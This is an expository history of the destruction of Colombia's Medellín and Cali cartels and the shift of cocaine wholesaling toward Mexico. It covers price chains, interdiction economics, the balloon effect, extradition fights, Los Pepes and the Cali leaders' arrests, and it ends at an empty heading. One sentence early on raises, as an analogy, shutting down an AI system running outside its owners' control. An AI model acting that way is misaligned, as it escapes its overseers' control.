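# The dismantling of the Medellín and Cali cartels and the shift of cocaine trafficking to Mexico

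## The cocaine supply chain and the kinds of displacement

The Medellín and Cali cartels, two Colombian trafficking organizations named after their home cities, dominated the world's cocaine trade in the 1980s and early 1990s. Between 1989 and 1996 the Colombian state, with American help, destroyed both. Cocaine kept reaching the United States, and Mexican traffickers, who had started as middlemen for the Colombians, became the trade's most powerful wholesalers. Cultivation of coca, the shrub whose leaves contain the drug, also shifted from Peru and Bolivia to Colombia.

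Cocaine routes, market power and cultivation moved separately, and the three movements need not share a cause. Many people still read these events as proof of the "balloon effect", the claim that suppressing a drug trade in one place makes it grow somewhere else. Whether suppression only relocates an activity is also an open question for police who shut down criminal websites and for anyone who may one day have to shut down an AI system running outside its owners' control. For cocaine, the answer depends a good deal on how the drug reached its buyers and what it cost at each stage.

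### From leaf to street

A kilogram of cocaine sold in an American city around 1985 began as roughly 500 kilograms of dried coca leaf, about what half a hectare in Peru yielded in a year. Official American estimates for that year put some 70,000 hectares of coca in Peru, 30,000 to 38,000 in Bolivia and 15,500 in Colombia. The growers were peasant farmers. Cultural Survival, an indigenous-rights organization, described intermediaries who brought them seeds and cuttings and promised a good price for the crop. Colombian money was often behind these intermediaries. The President's Commission on Organized Crime reported in *America's Habit* (1986) that Colombian organizations typically financed and protected the growers, who otherwise worked in small independent groups.

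In villages near the fields, workers used solvents to extract a crude coca paste from the leaf, then purified it into cocaine base. Cultural Survival estimated that each kilogram of finished cocaine required 2.5 kilograms of paste. Neither paste nor base was worth much. In *The organization and measurement of the international drug trade*, Reuter (1994) lists the leaf for one kilogram of cocaine at $650 in Peru in 1992 and the finished kilogram at $1,050 when it left Colombia. He gives no price for paste or base, but the amount needed for one kilogram must have sold for between $650 and $1,050.

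Light aircraft then carried the base to laboratories in Colombia, where refiners turned it into cocaine hydrochloride, a white powder. The Colombians controlled this step, and the commission thought it was the key to their hold on an estimated 75 percent of the cocaine entering the American market. This division of labor still held in 1995. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *The South American Cocaine Trade* (1996), Peru and Bolivia produced about 90 percent of the world's cocaine base that year, while the major Colombian groups made most of the hydrochloride.

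The commission estimated that private planes carried 62 percent of Colombia's cocaine exports, and ships and commercial airliners the rest. The pilots were usually Americans working for hire. Jack Devoe, who owned a small commuter airline in Florida, employed eight to ten contract pilots, who made over 100 trips in five years and brought in about 7,000 pounds of cocaine. They stopped at a Bahamian island where the police left them alone as long as Devoe paid on time. *Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a RAND study for the Pentagon, used the example of a pilot who earned $250,000 for flying 250 kilograms, or $1,000 a kilogram.

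Colombian organizations generally kept control of the cocaine through the first wholesale sale in the United States, and then a series of smaller American dealers took over. If each dealer sells to ten others, four sales break a 250-kilogram load into the 25-gram lots that a retailer buys. Reuter and colleagues put the number of links between importer and user at up to five. Based on the figures for 1985 and 1992, the last few links added most of the price.

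| Stage | Who handled it around 1985 | Price per kg, 1985 | Price per kg, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | Peasant farmers, mainly in Peru and Bolivia | – | $650 |
| Export from Colombia | Colombian refiners | $6,250 | $1,050 |
| Landed in the United States | Colombian exporters and hired American pilots | $32,000–40,000 | $23,000 |
| Wholesale, by the kilogram | Colombian distributors and their customers | $30,000–50,000 | $33,000 |
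| Wholesale, by the ounce | American dealers | $56,000–81,000 | $52,000 |
| Retail, by the gram | Small local sellers | $167,000–200,000 | $188,000 |

The 1992 column comes from Reuter. The 1985 export price and upper import price come from Reuter and colleagues. They warned that $40,000 was the price for one-kilogram deals and that larger lots sold for about 20 percent less. The other 1985 figures are official price ranges converted to kilograms, with the retail price adjusted for the 50 to 60 percent purity of street cocaine.

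### What a lost load costs

In the seizure records of the time, a typical planeload was 250 kilograms of cocaine. At the 1985 export price, that load cost its owner about $1.56 million, or $1.81 million with the pilot's fee. Sold by the gram, at around $180,000 a kilogram, it would have brought in $45 million. So when police seized the plane and announced a $45 million haul, the trafficker's out-of-pocket loss was about 4 percent of that, plus the aircraft. He also missed a sale at the American border worth about $8 million, enough to pay for the cocaine and pilots of four such loads. But he missed it only until he bought another load, and the commission noted that supply already exceeded demand.

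The American consumer organization Consumers Union had made the same point with figures for 1969. Smugglers that year lost cocaine worth $495,000 at South American prices, while the trade's retail sales were supposedly $720 million. Consumers Union also quoted an observer who compared the police habit of pricing bulk drugs at street value to pricing a bale of cotton as a hundred Dior dresses.

The same reasoning applies to steady losses as to single ones. If police seize a share *s* of everything sent, a trafficker has to buy 1/(1 − *s*) kilograms to deliver one, so the extra cost per delivered kilogram is the export price times *s*/(1 − *s*). If a fifth of shipments are lost, about the share of cocaine lost in 1985, the extra cost is about $1,560, or less than 1 percent of the retail price. If half are lost, it is $6,250, or 3.5 percent. Reuter and colleagues allowed for each dollar added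 at the border to add two dollars to the street price, since dealers tie up more money in stock and have more to fear from thieves. Even then, the increases would be less than 2 percent and 7 percent of the retail price.

They estimated that replacing the 25 tonnes seized in 1985 cost the whole trade between $500 million and $1 billion, against retail sales of about $25 billion. The sales figure is uncertain, because another official estimate put American consumption at only 72 tonnes. At that level, sales would be roughly $13 billion, and replacing the seized cocaine would cost between 4 and 8 percent of that. Such a loss is not negligible, but it is unlikely to drive traffickers out of the business.

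Besides destroying cocaine, interdiction (the seizure of drugs and smugglers on the way to market) puts pilots in prison, which leads other pilots to demand more money. To capture this effect, Reuter and colleagues built a simulation in which smugglers chose among eleven routes and shifted away from the risky ones. Raising the chance of interception from 20 to 50 percent on five routes increased seizures by 58 percent and smuggling costs by 38 percent. It added only about 4 percent to the cost of getting cocaine to the user, because smuggling made up only about a tenth of the final price. In a second version, which let higher prices reduce demand, consumption fell by 15 percent, and by 25 percent when ten routes became risky. Reductions of that size are somewhat at odds with the study's conclusion that more interdiction would change little. The researchers guessed many of the inputs, so neither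 version is reliable for much more than the general direction of the effects.

Kennedy, Reuter and Riley (1994) went further in *A Simple Economic Model of Cocaine Production*, concluding that governments could seize and destroy up to 70 percent of production with little effect on the market, provided that total production could still grow. The price list makes this more plausible, because at the 1992 export price, losing 70 percent adds about $2,450 to the cost of each kilogram that arrives, or 1.3 percent of what users paid.

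### Why "cartel" is a loose name

In economics, a cartel is a group of sellers who agree to hold back output to keep the price up. The Colombian traffickers either did not try to do this or failed, since the American wholesale price of cocaine fell from about $60,000 a kilogram in 1982 to $35,000 in 1986, while total demand apparently grew fast.

The Medellín cartel was a network of traffickers, including Pablo Escobar, the three Ochoa brothers, Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha and Carlos Lehder, who ran their own businesses but shared laboratories, transport, financing and gunmen. The Cali group worked in a similar way. Both pooled shipments, so that one plane or ship carried cocaine belonging to several exporters. Pooling spread the risk of seizure. An exporter with 50 kilograms on each of five planes loses as much on average as one with 250 kilograms on a single plane, but no single seizure ruins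 him. Pooling also let smaller exporters use pilots and landing strips they could not afford alone.

Observers at the time disagreed about how far this amounted to one organization. The President's Commission described large groups with specialized divisions for processing, transport, finance and violence, which oversaw each shipment from the coca field to the American wholesaler. Reuter and colleagues assumed a competitive market with many importers, in which traffickers mostly sold to one another at arm's length. The price record fits the second view better, and the commission conceded that small smugglers operated, mostly as contractors to the bigger groups. The customary name "cartel" is acceptable if it means a network of partly independent traffickers, but it is misleading if it implies that a few arrests could shut down the organization, since growers, pilots and buyers who worked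 on contract for one exporter could work for another.

### Displacement and the balloon effect

Displacement is the movement of an illegal activity because of enforcement. Dávalos and Morales (2022), in *Diffusion of crime control benefits*, trace the usual classification to the criminologist Thomas Reppetto, who pointed out in 1976 that offenders under pressure may change their place, time, victim or method, or take up another kind of crime. For cocaine the useful distinctions are these:

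- Place: after Colombian authorities destroyed three major laboratories in 1984, some traffickers moved their refining to Bolivia and Peru.
- Route: when American agencies concentrated on South Florida, smugglers began landing cocaine elsewhere along the Gulf Coast and sending it directly from Colombia's west coast to California.
- Method: smugglers turned from small planes to commercial ships, on which American seizures tripled between 1985 and 1986.
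- Group: as pressure on the Colombians grew, Bolivian and Peruvian refiners who had seemed to work for them began to operate on their own.

The evidence is weakest for the change of method, because seizures reflect where police look as well as where smugglers go. Any of these changes counts as displacement only if enforcement caused it. By 1978, for example, Colombian traffickers had pushed aside the Cuban exiles who used to distribute their cocaine in Florida. This change of group was ordinary competition rather than displacement, because the Colombians did it to take the whole business for themselves.

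Displacement can hurt traffickers even when it does not stop them, because moving also costs money. The President's Commission on Organized Crime observed that boats avoiding Florida by taking the longer eastern routes through the Caribbean needed bigger hulls, larger crews and better electronics.

Enforcement in one place may also reduce crime nearby, the opposite of displacement. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Dávalos and Morales found this pattern for aerial spraying of coca in Colombian municipalities. They note that studies of other crimes have found partial displacement, no displacement, or diffusion, and that complete displacement is uncommon.

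The balloon metaphor came out of criticism of American anti-drug campaigns in South America, and by 1996 it was appearing in the titles of academic articles. It compares displacement to the way air moves to one end of a balloon when the other is squeezed. Two related terms are the "cockroach effect" and the "hydra effect". Garzon Vergara (2016), in *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America*, reserves the first for criminal groups that flee to new territory. In the second, two new routes or bosses replace each one that police remove.

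Testing the balloon effect requires estimating the leakage rate, the share of the suppressed quantity that enforcement displaces elsewhere. If enforcement cuts a trade by 100 tonnes in one country, the trade might grow by 60 tonnes elsewhere. If 20 of those tonnes would have appeared anyway, because demand was rising or a new road had opened, enforcement displaced 40 and the leakage rate is 0.4. In its full form, the balloon effect implies a rate of about 1. A rate of 0 means that nothing moved, and diffusion of benefits would make the rate negative. Most popular uses of the metaphor require only that something moved somewhere, a far weaker claim that is almost impossible to refute. The rate may also depend on what is measured, since coca cultivation can shift while routes stay the same, and on distance, since coca might decline in the next municipality and spread in the next country.

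The price chain makes a high leakage rate plausible. Tripling what Peruvian farmers earned for their leaf in 1992 would have added $1,300 to a kilogram of cocaine that sold for $188,000, so traffickers could afford to pay growers almost anywhere to start planting. In *Eternal Hope*, Reuter (1985) called the list of countries able to supply illegal drugs "readily expandable". But the leakage rate is hard to measure, because nobody has reliable figures for the flow along any one route or for how hard each government was pressing. According to InSight Crime, which reports on organized crime in Latin America, Reuter later called the balloon effect an over-simplification for cocaine routes. Smugglers respond to more than government pressure, and also choose routes for their geography, for a shared language or for officials they can bribe.

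He did accept one case of displacement. In the early 2000s, authorities in Amsterdam began searching every passenger on flights from the Netherlands Antilles, islands just north of Venezuela. They caught more couriers at first and then far fewer. Around the same time, cocaine from Venezuela started turning up in West Africa, especially Guinea-Bissau, on its way to Europe. The timing and the shared point of departure make displacement the likely explanation, though counts of airport couriers don't measure how much of the cocaine that stopped coming through Amsterdam moved to the new route.

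## How the Medellín cartel was destroyed

The Medellín traffickers feared extradition to the United States more than any other action by the Colombian state. They could bribe Colombian judges or have them killed, but judges in Florida were much harder to reach and handed down very long sentences. Escobar and several other leaders fought extradition under the name "the Extraditables", with the slogan that they preferred a grave in Colombia to a prison in the United States. Much of their violence against the state from 1984 to 1991 was over extradition.

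### The fight over extradition

Colombia and the United States signed an extradition treaty in September 1979. It allowed Colombia to hand over its own citizens, which many Colombians considered a violation of sovereignty. Its approval also had a technical defect. The president was abroad in November 1980 when the law approving the treaty needed his signature, so a minister signed instead, although the constitution did not let a president delegate his powers over foreign relations (Nagle, 1991, *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Fear*).

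The extradition treaty took effect in March 1982, but President Belisario Betancur at first refused to extradite Colombians. He changed his mind after gunmen murdered his justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, on 30 April 1984. Lara Bonilla had publicly argued with Carlos Lehder about extradition, and suspicion fell on Lehder and the rest of the cartel. Betancur declared a state of siege and agreed to enforce the treaty. Within weeks the American embassy sent a cable advising Washington to "strike while the iron is hot" with helicopters and extradition requests, and warning that support for the campaign was already starting to erode (National Security Archive, 2022).

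The traffickers threatened the judges who would have to approve extraditions, and gunmen killed several over the next two years. In November 1985, while the Supreme Court was considering whether the treaty was constitutional, guerrillas of the M-19 movement seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá and took the justices hostage. Eleven justices died when the army stormed the building, and the court lost important records on extradition. Nagle writes that the cartels may have financed the guerrillas.

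In December 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the law approving the extradition treaty because a minister had signed it instead of the president. By then Colombia had extradited 20 of its citizens, none of them a leading trafficker, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. President Virgilio Barco signed the law himself, but the court rejected it again in June 1987. The judges had good reason to fear the threats against them, but the legal defect was real, and nobody can tell how much the threats affected the outcome. In December 1987 the United States asked Colombia to extradite Jorge Luis Ochoa, who was in prison in Bogotá for a customs offense involving fighting bulls. The justice minister refused because no extradition treaty was in force between the two countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

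Barco brought extradition back in August 1989, after gunmen murdered Luis Carlos Galán, a presidential candidate. His emergency decree let the justice ministry send suspects to the United States without consulting the Supreme Court. The Los Angeles Times' *Top Colombian Court Upholds Law Extraditing Drug Barons* reports that the court upheld this decree but struck down another that security forces had been using to confiscate traffickers' property. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Extradition Rules Altered by Court*, judges of the same court said that Barco could not extradite anyone under emergency powers, though he could do so under a 101-year-old treaty.

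Colombia extradited 14 suspects to the United States in roughly the first year of the decree. Sherman (1991), in *United States International Drug Control Policy, Extradition, and the Rule of Law*, argued that all of them were minor figures who could not afford the protection that major traffickers bought. American newspapers had called one of them, José Rafael Abello, the fourth-ranking man in the Medellín cartel. Nobody established at his trial that he held any position in it, but he was still sentenced to 30 years. Extradition did little to remove the cartel's leaders. It worked better as a threat, because they were willing to fight a war, and later to go to prison in Colombia, to avoid it.

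The war was at its worst after Galán's death. In November 1989 a bomb destroyed Avianca Flight 203 and killed 110 people. CNN (2003) described the bombing as an attempt to kill César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as a candidate and later won the presidency, but the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026) writes in its official history that the cartel wanted to silence an informant on board. A New York court convicted the cartel's chief assassin, Dandeny Muñoz Mosquera, of the bombing in 1994. Sherman doubted that traffickers had committed all the violence Colombians blamed on them, in a country that also had many guerrilla and paramilitary groups, but few people dispute the cartel's part in the best-known attacks.

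The Extraditables got what they wanted in July 1991, when a new constitution, drafted by an elected assembly, banned the extradition of native Colombians. Congress lifted the ban in December 1997. The Colombian outlet Sur connects this decision to prosecutors' investigation, under way at the time, of drug money in President Ernesto Samper's election campaign. The amendment, the Congreso de Colombia's *Acto Legislativo Número 01 de 1997*, allows Colombia to extradite its citizens for crimes committed abroad, but only if they committed them after it took effect. The Constitutional Court gave that date as 17 December 1997 in *Sentencia C-543/98* (1998). The surviving Medellín leaders therefore could not be extradited for their trafficking in the 1980s.

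### Five of six leaders gone

The cartel was losing its leaders throughout this struggle, starting with Lehder. A Florida grand jury had indicted him in 1981, and Colombia extradited him in February 1987, in the few months between Barco's signature and the court's second ruling. An American court sentenced him to 135 years in prison but later reduced the sentence because he testified against the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega. American cocaine imports still rose in the two years after his arrest.

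Police killed Gonzalo Rodríguez Gacha in 1989. Colombian investigators had found papers that led to his foreign bank accounts, and the DEA and its partners froze more than $80 million, one of the largest seizures of a trafficker's money by then. Sherman said that anyone with a reputation as a drug baron had little chance of leaving Colombia alive.

President Gaviria offered traffickers who surrendered and confessed a trial in Colombia and a reduced sentence, and the three Ochoa brothers accepted. Fabio surrendered in December 1990, Jorge Luis in January 1991 and Juan David in February. Also in January, police killed Escobar's top assassin, David Ricardo Prisco, and his brother. The two were wanted for crimes including the murders of 50 Medellín police officers.

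By the spring of 1991, Escobar was the only one of the six best-known leaders still free. The manhunt came later, so it does not explain the loss of the other leaders, which was due in good part to the offer of surrender. The DEA (2026) also considers the cartel to have been severely damaged before Escobar died.

Escobar took the offer too, on much better terms. He surrendered in June 1991 and moved into a prison in Envigado, beside Medellín, known as La Catedral. The government had agreed to let soldiers and bodyguards of his own choosing guard the prison, and in return it wanted an end to the bombings. Escobar ran his business there without having to hide from the police or rivals.

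The arrangement lasted a year. Investigators confirmed that Escobar had ordered the murder of 22 of his own associates, and that his men had tortured and killed one or two of them on the prison grounds. The dead included leaders of the Galeano and Moncada groups, which had trafficked cocaine with him. In July 1992 the government tried to move him to a more secure prison in Bogotá, but he had enough warning to walk out first. Prosecutors charged 28 guards with helping him. The American embassy said the decision to transfer him was correct but "executed with unbelievable incompetence", and blamed corruption above all.

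Escobar's murder of his partners did him more harm than his escape from prison did the government. A network of partly independent traffickers works only if its members can deal with each other safely. After the killings, the victims' relatives and employees, who knew Escobar's people and habits, had a reason to help his enemies.

### What the hunters contributed

The hunt for Escobar lasted 17 months and centered on the Search Bloc, a special police unit of several hundred men under Colonel Hugo Martínez. Barco had created an earlier version in 1986, and the police tried to staff it with men who would not take bribes. The Bloc's job was to raid Escobar's hiding places and kill or capture the gunmen, couriers and bodyguards around him, so that each move became harder for him. It continued this work through the Christmas holidays of 1992, when no commander of an operational unit received leave.

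The United States paid for part of this. In February 1992, five months before the escape, the two governments agreed to redirect about $75 million in aid from the Colombian military to the National Police, according to the National Security Archive. American officials had complained that the army was using the money to fight guerrillas. The redirected aid was for police work in general, not specifically for the hunt, but it strengthened the force that would carry it out.

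American technology helped to find Escobar. Military C-130 aircraft flew over Colombia, and the Council of State, a high Colombian court, questioned whether Gaviria could permit the flights without consulting it. He replied that the planes carried technical equipment and no weapons. The equipment had to pick up Escobar's radio and telephone calls. Directional antennas in two places each show the line along which a signal arrives, and the transmitter is where the lines cross. The method works only while the target keeps talking, so Escobar kept his calls under two minutes and sometimes made them from a moving taxi. The embassy suspected that press reports about the flights had already made him more cautious.

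By March 1993 the embassy was praising the "great strides in tactical capability (which we provided)" in the search. It had an obvious interest in saying so, because it was requesting more military aid in the same cable. Antennas also could do little about the money, bodyguards and safe houses that let Escobar keep moving. The Search Bloc and a group of criminals were both wearing these down.

### Los Pepes

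In early 1993, bombs began exploding at Escobar family properties. A group calling itself Los Pepes, short for "People Persecuted by Pablo Escobar", took up the campaign and killed his associates. Its leader was Fidel Castaño, a trafficker and paramilitary chief who had once worked with Escobar. The embassy at first guessed that the Galeano and Moncada groups were taking revenge, or that "rogue policemen" were giving Escobar "a taste of his own medicine".

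Los Pepes attacked people the police could not lawfully attack, such as Escobar's lawyers and relatives. They also killed some of his top lieutenants, as the security forces did. In its report on March 1993, the embassy counted four killed so far that month, two by each. It thought the pressure from both might explain why Escobar's bombings had become less frequent. Los Pepes announced in April that they were disbanding, but Escobar dismissed this as a trick in a letter to the attorney general. In June the embassy also concluded that they were probably still active. By July Escobar's family had scattered across several countries.

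The Cali traffickers financed Los Pepes, according to a State Department intelligence profile of Castaño from May 1994. The profile is one of 36 declassified documents on the affair published by the National Security Archive (2008). The most detailed, a secret embassy cable from August 1993, draws on American intelligence monitoring of meetings between Gaviria and his security chiefs. At a meeting in April, the director of the National Police, General Miguel Antonio Gómez Padilla, said he had ordered a senior intelligence officer to stay in contact with Castaño to collect intelligence. A few days later Gaviria ordered the cooperation to stop and told the head of police intelligence to "pass the word" that Los Pepes must dissolve at once. The embassy took his choice of messenger as a sign that he believed the police were in touch with the group.

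The attorney general, Gustavo de Greiff, meanwhile had what the embassy called "very good" new evidence linking key members of the Search Bloc to the crimes of Los Pepes. A former member of the unit had reportedly named more than ten colleagues before he disappeared in May 1993. But he had been working for an official with alleged ties to Cali, which stood to gain from evidence that could embarrass the government.

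These documents leave little doubt that the police and Los Pepes were in contact. The Archive goes further and treats it as certain that the Search Bloc exchanged information with Los Pepes. There is better evidence that Los Pepes gave information to the police than that the police gave information to Los Pepes. Gómez Padilla described an order to obtain information from Castaño, and according to the State Department profile, Los Pepes told officials where Escobar was. The claim that the police gave Los Pepes information, which the group could use to choose victims, rests more on suspicion. According to the CIA, the defense minister, Rafael Pardo, was worried that the police were doing this. De Greiff's evidence may have proved it, but that evidence is not among the documents.

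It is even less certain whether American intelligence reached the killers. In November 1993, the CIA appointed a panel to list everything the United States had given the Search Bloc that might have been passed on. The panel learned that the embassy's task force had kept no record of what it told the Colombians. Someone else had kept a log, which the panel was still trying to get when it briefed White House staff after Escobar's death. The released papers do not include the panel's conclusions. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, sued for the files. Colombia Reports wrote that a federal judge rejected the CIA's claim that releasing documents containing the words "Pablo Escobar" could harm national security.

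The documents also do not show whether any American official approved of the contacts, or how long they lasted. The CIA wrote that it had no evidence Gaviria would sanction police support for Los Pepes, but that his demands for results might push subordinates toward them. Washington knew of the allegations during the hunt. In October 1993 the State Department told the embassy to press for the removal of a Search Bloc member accused of human rights abuses. Ambassador Morris Busby replied that a review of his files revealed "nothing extraordinary". American agents had also dealt with similar people before. In 1991 DEA agents and Colombian police met paramilitary leaders from the Magdalena valley, some of whom had earlier helped train the cartel's gunmen. According to a DEA report, the contact "seemed logical" because these men were now fighting the Medellín cartel. Because the meeting took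 place well before Los Pepes existed, it is evidence that the agents were willing to deal with such men, but not that they did so in 1993.

### Escobar's death and what Cali gained

On 2 December 1993 Escobar telephoned his family, whom the government was holding in a Bogotá hotel, and stayed on the line long enough for direction-finding equipment to locate him in a house in a middle-class part of Medellín. He and his one remaining bodyguard exchanged fire with the police and tried to escape over the neighboring roofs. According to the official account, the police shot both men dead there. Escobar's family maintains that he killed himself.

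Terrorism had brought Escobar to this point, although it had served him well for years. It worked best when he could threaten someone who had to make a decision alone, such as a judge handling an extradition case. But each prominent murder made it harder for the government to leave him alone. Lara Bonilla's murder turned Betancur in favor of extradition, and Galán's led Barco to revive it. Parts of the state had previously been on good terms with the cartel. A 1988 CIA report described how the intelligence chief of an army brigade in Medellín had worked with traffickers throughout 1987 to assassinate suspected leftists. An organization that bombed airliners and killed dozens of policemen was a much less acceptable partner. By 1993, according to the CIA, Gaviria feared that his economic program would suffer if he did not catch Escobar soon.

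The Cali traffickers sold the same drug but posed as honest businessmen and relied more on bribes. The DEA says the government did not pursue them aggressively because they were less violent. The state had united against Escobar because of his war on it, and only secondarily because of cocaine. That made other cocaine traffickers possible allies. It also means the hunt should be judged mainly by whether it ended his violence, which it did, and not by how much cocaine left Colombia afterwards.

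Paying Los Pepes was a good investment for Cali. Escobar was an enemy and a competitor, and Cali could take over his customers without building anything new, because it already bought cocaine base in Peru and Bolivia and had distributors in New York and other American cities. There are no sales figures from which to calculate how much business Cali gained from his fall. It had been expanding in the northeastern United States since the 1980s, so some of its later growth would have come anyway and does not count as displacement.

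Cali also gained a hold over the police. In its August 1993 cable, the embassy worried that the traffickers might be able to prove crimes by the Search Bloc or payments to senior officers, and use the proof as "a powerful tool" in negotiating their surrender. Gómez Padilla resigned that December because, the embassy reported, he was disturbed by Cali's influence at many levels of government. His successor, General Octavio Vargas Silva, had led the campaign against Escobar, and the press attributed part of his success to help from Cali. Castaño also fought left-wing guerrillas, and American military intelligence doubted that the government would pursue someone so useful. The State Department warned in May 1994 that he could become "a new Escobar".

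Samper, then a presidential candidate, told the American ambassador in February 1994 that the Cali cartel was worse than Escobar, because it had penetrated Colombian society at almost every level.

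## How the Cali cartel collapsed and who replaced it in Colombia

Samper won the presidency four months later. Within days, Colombians heard recordings of the Cali cartel's leaders discussing payments to his campaign, which most accounts put at about $6 million. Samper denied knowing about the money. The cartel had hoped the payments would protect it, but the scandal gave Samper a pressing reason to prove that he was not under its control.

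### Bribes and cells

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug war* (2011), former legislators, governors and mayors worked as lobbyists for the Cali cartel. They arranged meetings with politicians and spread the word that the cartel was generous to its friends. Elected officials received cash, cars and luxury vacations. Taxi drivers in Cali reported suspicious police movements. Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela, who did the cartel's long-term planning, owned a chain of more than 400 drugstores, which helped him pass as a businessman.

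The Cali leaders were less violent than Escobar and avoided open war on the state, with its bombings and murders of ministers, but they still used violence. They employed about 150 bodyguards and a small team of assassins, and once paid more than $1 million for British mercenaries to hunt Escobar. The U.S. Department of Justice links one of the leaders, José Santacruz Londoño, to the murder of the journalist Manuel de Dios Unanue in New York.

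In the United States, the cartel divided its work among small cells that each handled a task such as storing cocaine or sending money home. According to the DEA, the director of each cell was always a Colombian who reported to the leaders in Colombia. Because members of one cell knew little about the others, an arrest exposed only a few people. The cartel also gave sensitive jobs to people with relatives in Colombia, because it could harm those relatives if an employee talked.

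This arrangement protected the leaders when lower-ranking members were arrested, but it did little to protect the cartel from a traitor near the top. Gilberto's brother Miguel ran the daily business and wanted to know every detail, down to the markings on each package. He also kept records. In *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, the American political scientist Michael Kenney describes files on the cars and license plates of the police unit hunting the cartel, and a manual that advised employees running stash houses in American suburbs to mow the lawn and go to the movies on Thursday nights.

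Such records helped a large organization pass on what it had learned, but they were also evidence. When Colombian authorities arrested the cartel's chief accountant, Guillermo Pallomari, in 1994, they found computer files on hundreds of accounts. Bribery had kept the cartel safe for years, but when the authorities captured Miguel a year later, they also seized detailed records of its payments to prominent Colombians.

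### How the protection failed

Prosecutors used these records in a corruption investigation known as Proceso 8000, after its file number. The investigation sent several politicians to prison, and those jailed also included Samper's campaign treasurer and his former campaign manager, Fernando Botero, who had become defense minister. In January 1996, Botero said that Samper had known about the Cali money. The lower house of Congress cleared Samper that June, but the United States canceled his visa the next month.

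The United States could also press him through its drug certification process. American law required the president to certify each year that countries involved in the drug trade were cooperating against it. A country that failed lost most American aid and could expect the United States to vote against its loans from international development banks. In March 1995 President Clinton found that Colombia had not cooperated fully, but waived the penalties in the national interest. He decertified Colombia outright in March 1996 and again in 1997.

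Police captured three of Cali's four top leaders between June and August 1995. Full decertification came seven months later, so it cannot have caused those arrests, though the threat of it may have. That threat and the scandal both gave Samper reason to go after the cartel, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

In 1992 the DEA adopted what it called the Kingpin Strategy. Headquarters chose a limited number of trafficking organizations and directed investigations of their chemical supplies, finances, transport and communications, as well as their leadership in the United States. This was broader than what "kingpin strategy" usually means now, which is enforcement aimed at an organization's leaders. In 1994 the agency added a Special Operations Division, which helped field offices combine wiretaps from different cities into a single case.

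In Operation Dinero, American agents ran a bank on the Caribbean island of Anguilla and offered to launder money. The Cali cartel asked the bank to sell a Picasso, a Rubens and a Reynolds, which the agents seized. According to the DEA, the operation led to 116 arrests and the seizure of nine tons of cocaine. In April 1995 another undercover operation, Green Ice II, ended with 109 arrests, mostly of senior cell leaders and money brokers.

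A panel host in the DEA Museum's *The Kingpin Strategy* (2021) called the strategy "extremely effective", but the featured speaker was Robert Bonner, who headed the DEA when the strategy began. The cartel lost cocaine, money and managers in the United States to these operations, but it could replace all of them as long as its leaders were free in Cali. After an earlier Green Ice investigation, the leaders set up a counterintelligence unit of financial experts and former police officers to study what had gone wrong.

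The authorities needed help from inside the cartel to find its leaders. Jorge Salcedo, an engineer with a military background, had joined the cartel to help it kill Escobar and later took charge of the Rodríguez family's security. In 1995 the cartel told him to organize the murder of Pallomari, the accountant, who knew a great deal about the cartel. Salcedo did not want to do it, but refusing would have endangered him and his family, so he contacted American officials.

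The cartel's threats had kept employees quiet for years, but they gave Salcedo, its security chief, a reason to betray it. With his help, police and two DEA agents traced Miguel to an apartment. They didn't find the hidden compartment where Miguel was crouching, and a policeman on the cartel's payroll helped him escape. Salcedo kept working with the Americans, and the police caught Miguel in another raid on 6 August 1995. The United States resettled Salcedo with his relatives and paid him about $1.7 million.

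| Leader | Role | How the cartel lost him | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela | Long-term planning | Police arrested him at home on 9 June 1995 | Pleaded guilty in Miami in 2006; died in an American prison in 2022 |
| José Santacruz Londoño | Distribution cells in the United States | Police arrested him in a restaurant on 4 July 1995 | Escaped in January 1996; died that March, in a shootout with police by the official account |
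| Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela | Daily management | Police arrested him in a raid on 6 August 1995 | Pleaded guilty in Miami in 2006 |
| Hélmer "Pacho" Herrera | Distribution in New York | Surrendered around the start of September 1996 | A gunman killed him in prison in November 1998 |

Several lesser figures also surrendered in the summer of 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia’s Drug Cartels Give Way to Smaller, More Flexible Traffickers* reports that foreign diplomats insisted a year later that the jailed leaders were still running their businesses, while Colombian police replied that there was nothing left to run. The diplomats were at least partly right. After Miguel's conviction, police found a 17-page guide to flying drugs abroad in his cell, with advice on avoiding American radar and making sure bribed officials kept their word. Colombia eventually extradited both brothers for crimes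 committed after December 1997, by which time they had been in prison for more than two years.

### The successors

The police expected the cartel's successors to be weak. "We are going to pulverize them", said Colonel Benjamín Núñez, who led the unit hunting traffickers in Cali. By September 1996, smaller groups ran the trade. Each specialized in one task and formed temporary alliances with others to put a shipment together. Their leaders had learned the business as junior employees of the Medellín and Cali cartels.

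The most cohesive of these groups, which became known as the Norte del Valle cartel, came from small cities in the north of the Cauca valley, not far from Cali. Its leaders knew from their time with Cali how to collect cocaine base, but according to Núñez they lacked the foreign contacts to ship the finished drug. They paid middlemen to ship it, some of whom used old marijuana routes along the coast.

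Armed groups took over other parts of the business. Leftist guerrillas in the coca regions had made traffickers process the leaf locally, because peasants earned more from paste, and by 1996 the guerrillas controlled some laboratories. The right-wing paramilitaries who fought them united in 1997 as the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC). Their first leader was Carlos Castaño, whose brother Fidel had led Los Pepes. InSight Crime's *20 Years After Pablo* attributes much of the AUC's growth to former members of the Medellín cartel, especially those who had joined Los Pepes against Escobar.

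InSight Crime calls the AUC and the Norte del Valle cartel "drug federations", within which specialized "baby cartels" ran laboratories or shipped cocaine by sea. This account differs somewhat from that of the police, who described a trade broken into many small firms. A laboratory owner with a dozen employees might run an independent business but still need an armed group's permission to operate. Counting only the small firms or only the armed groups therefore gives a misleading view of how centralized the trade was.

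General Rosso José Serrano, who headed the National Police, put the number of small trafficking firms at 350 to 400, and a study for the United Nations counted 438. Kenney writes that many had ten to fifteen members, while each of the roughly ten core organizations of the cartel era had one or two hundred full-time employees. Those core organizations had supplied about 60 percent of the cocaine reaching American and European markets.

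### Why small groups survived

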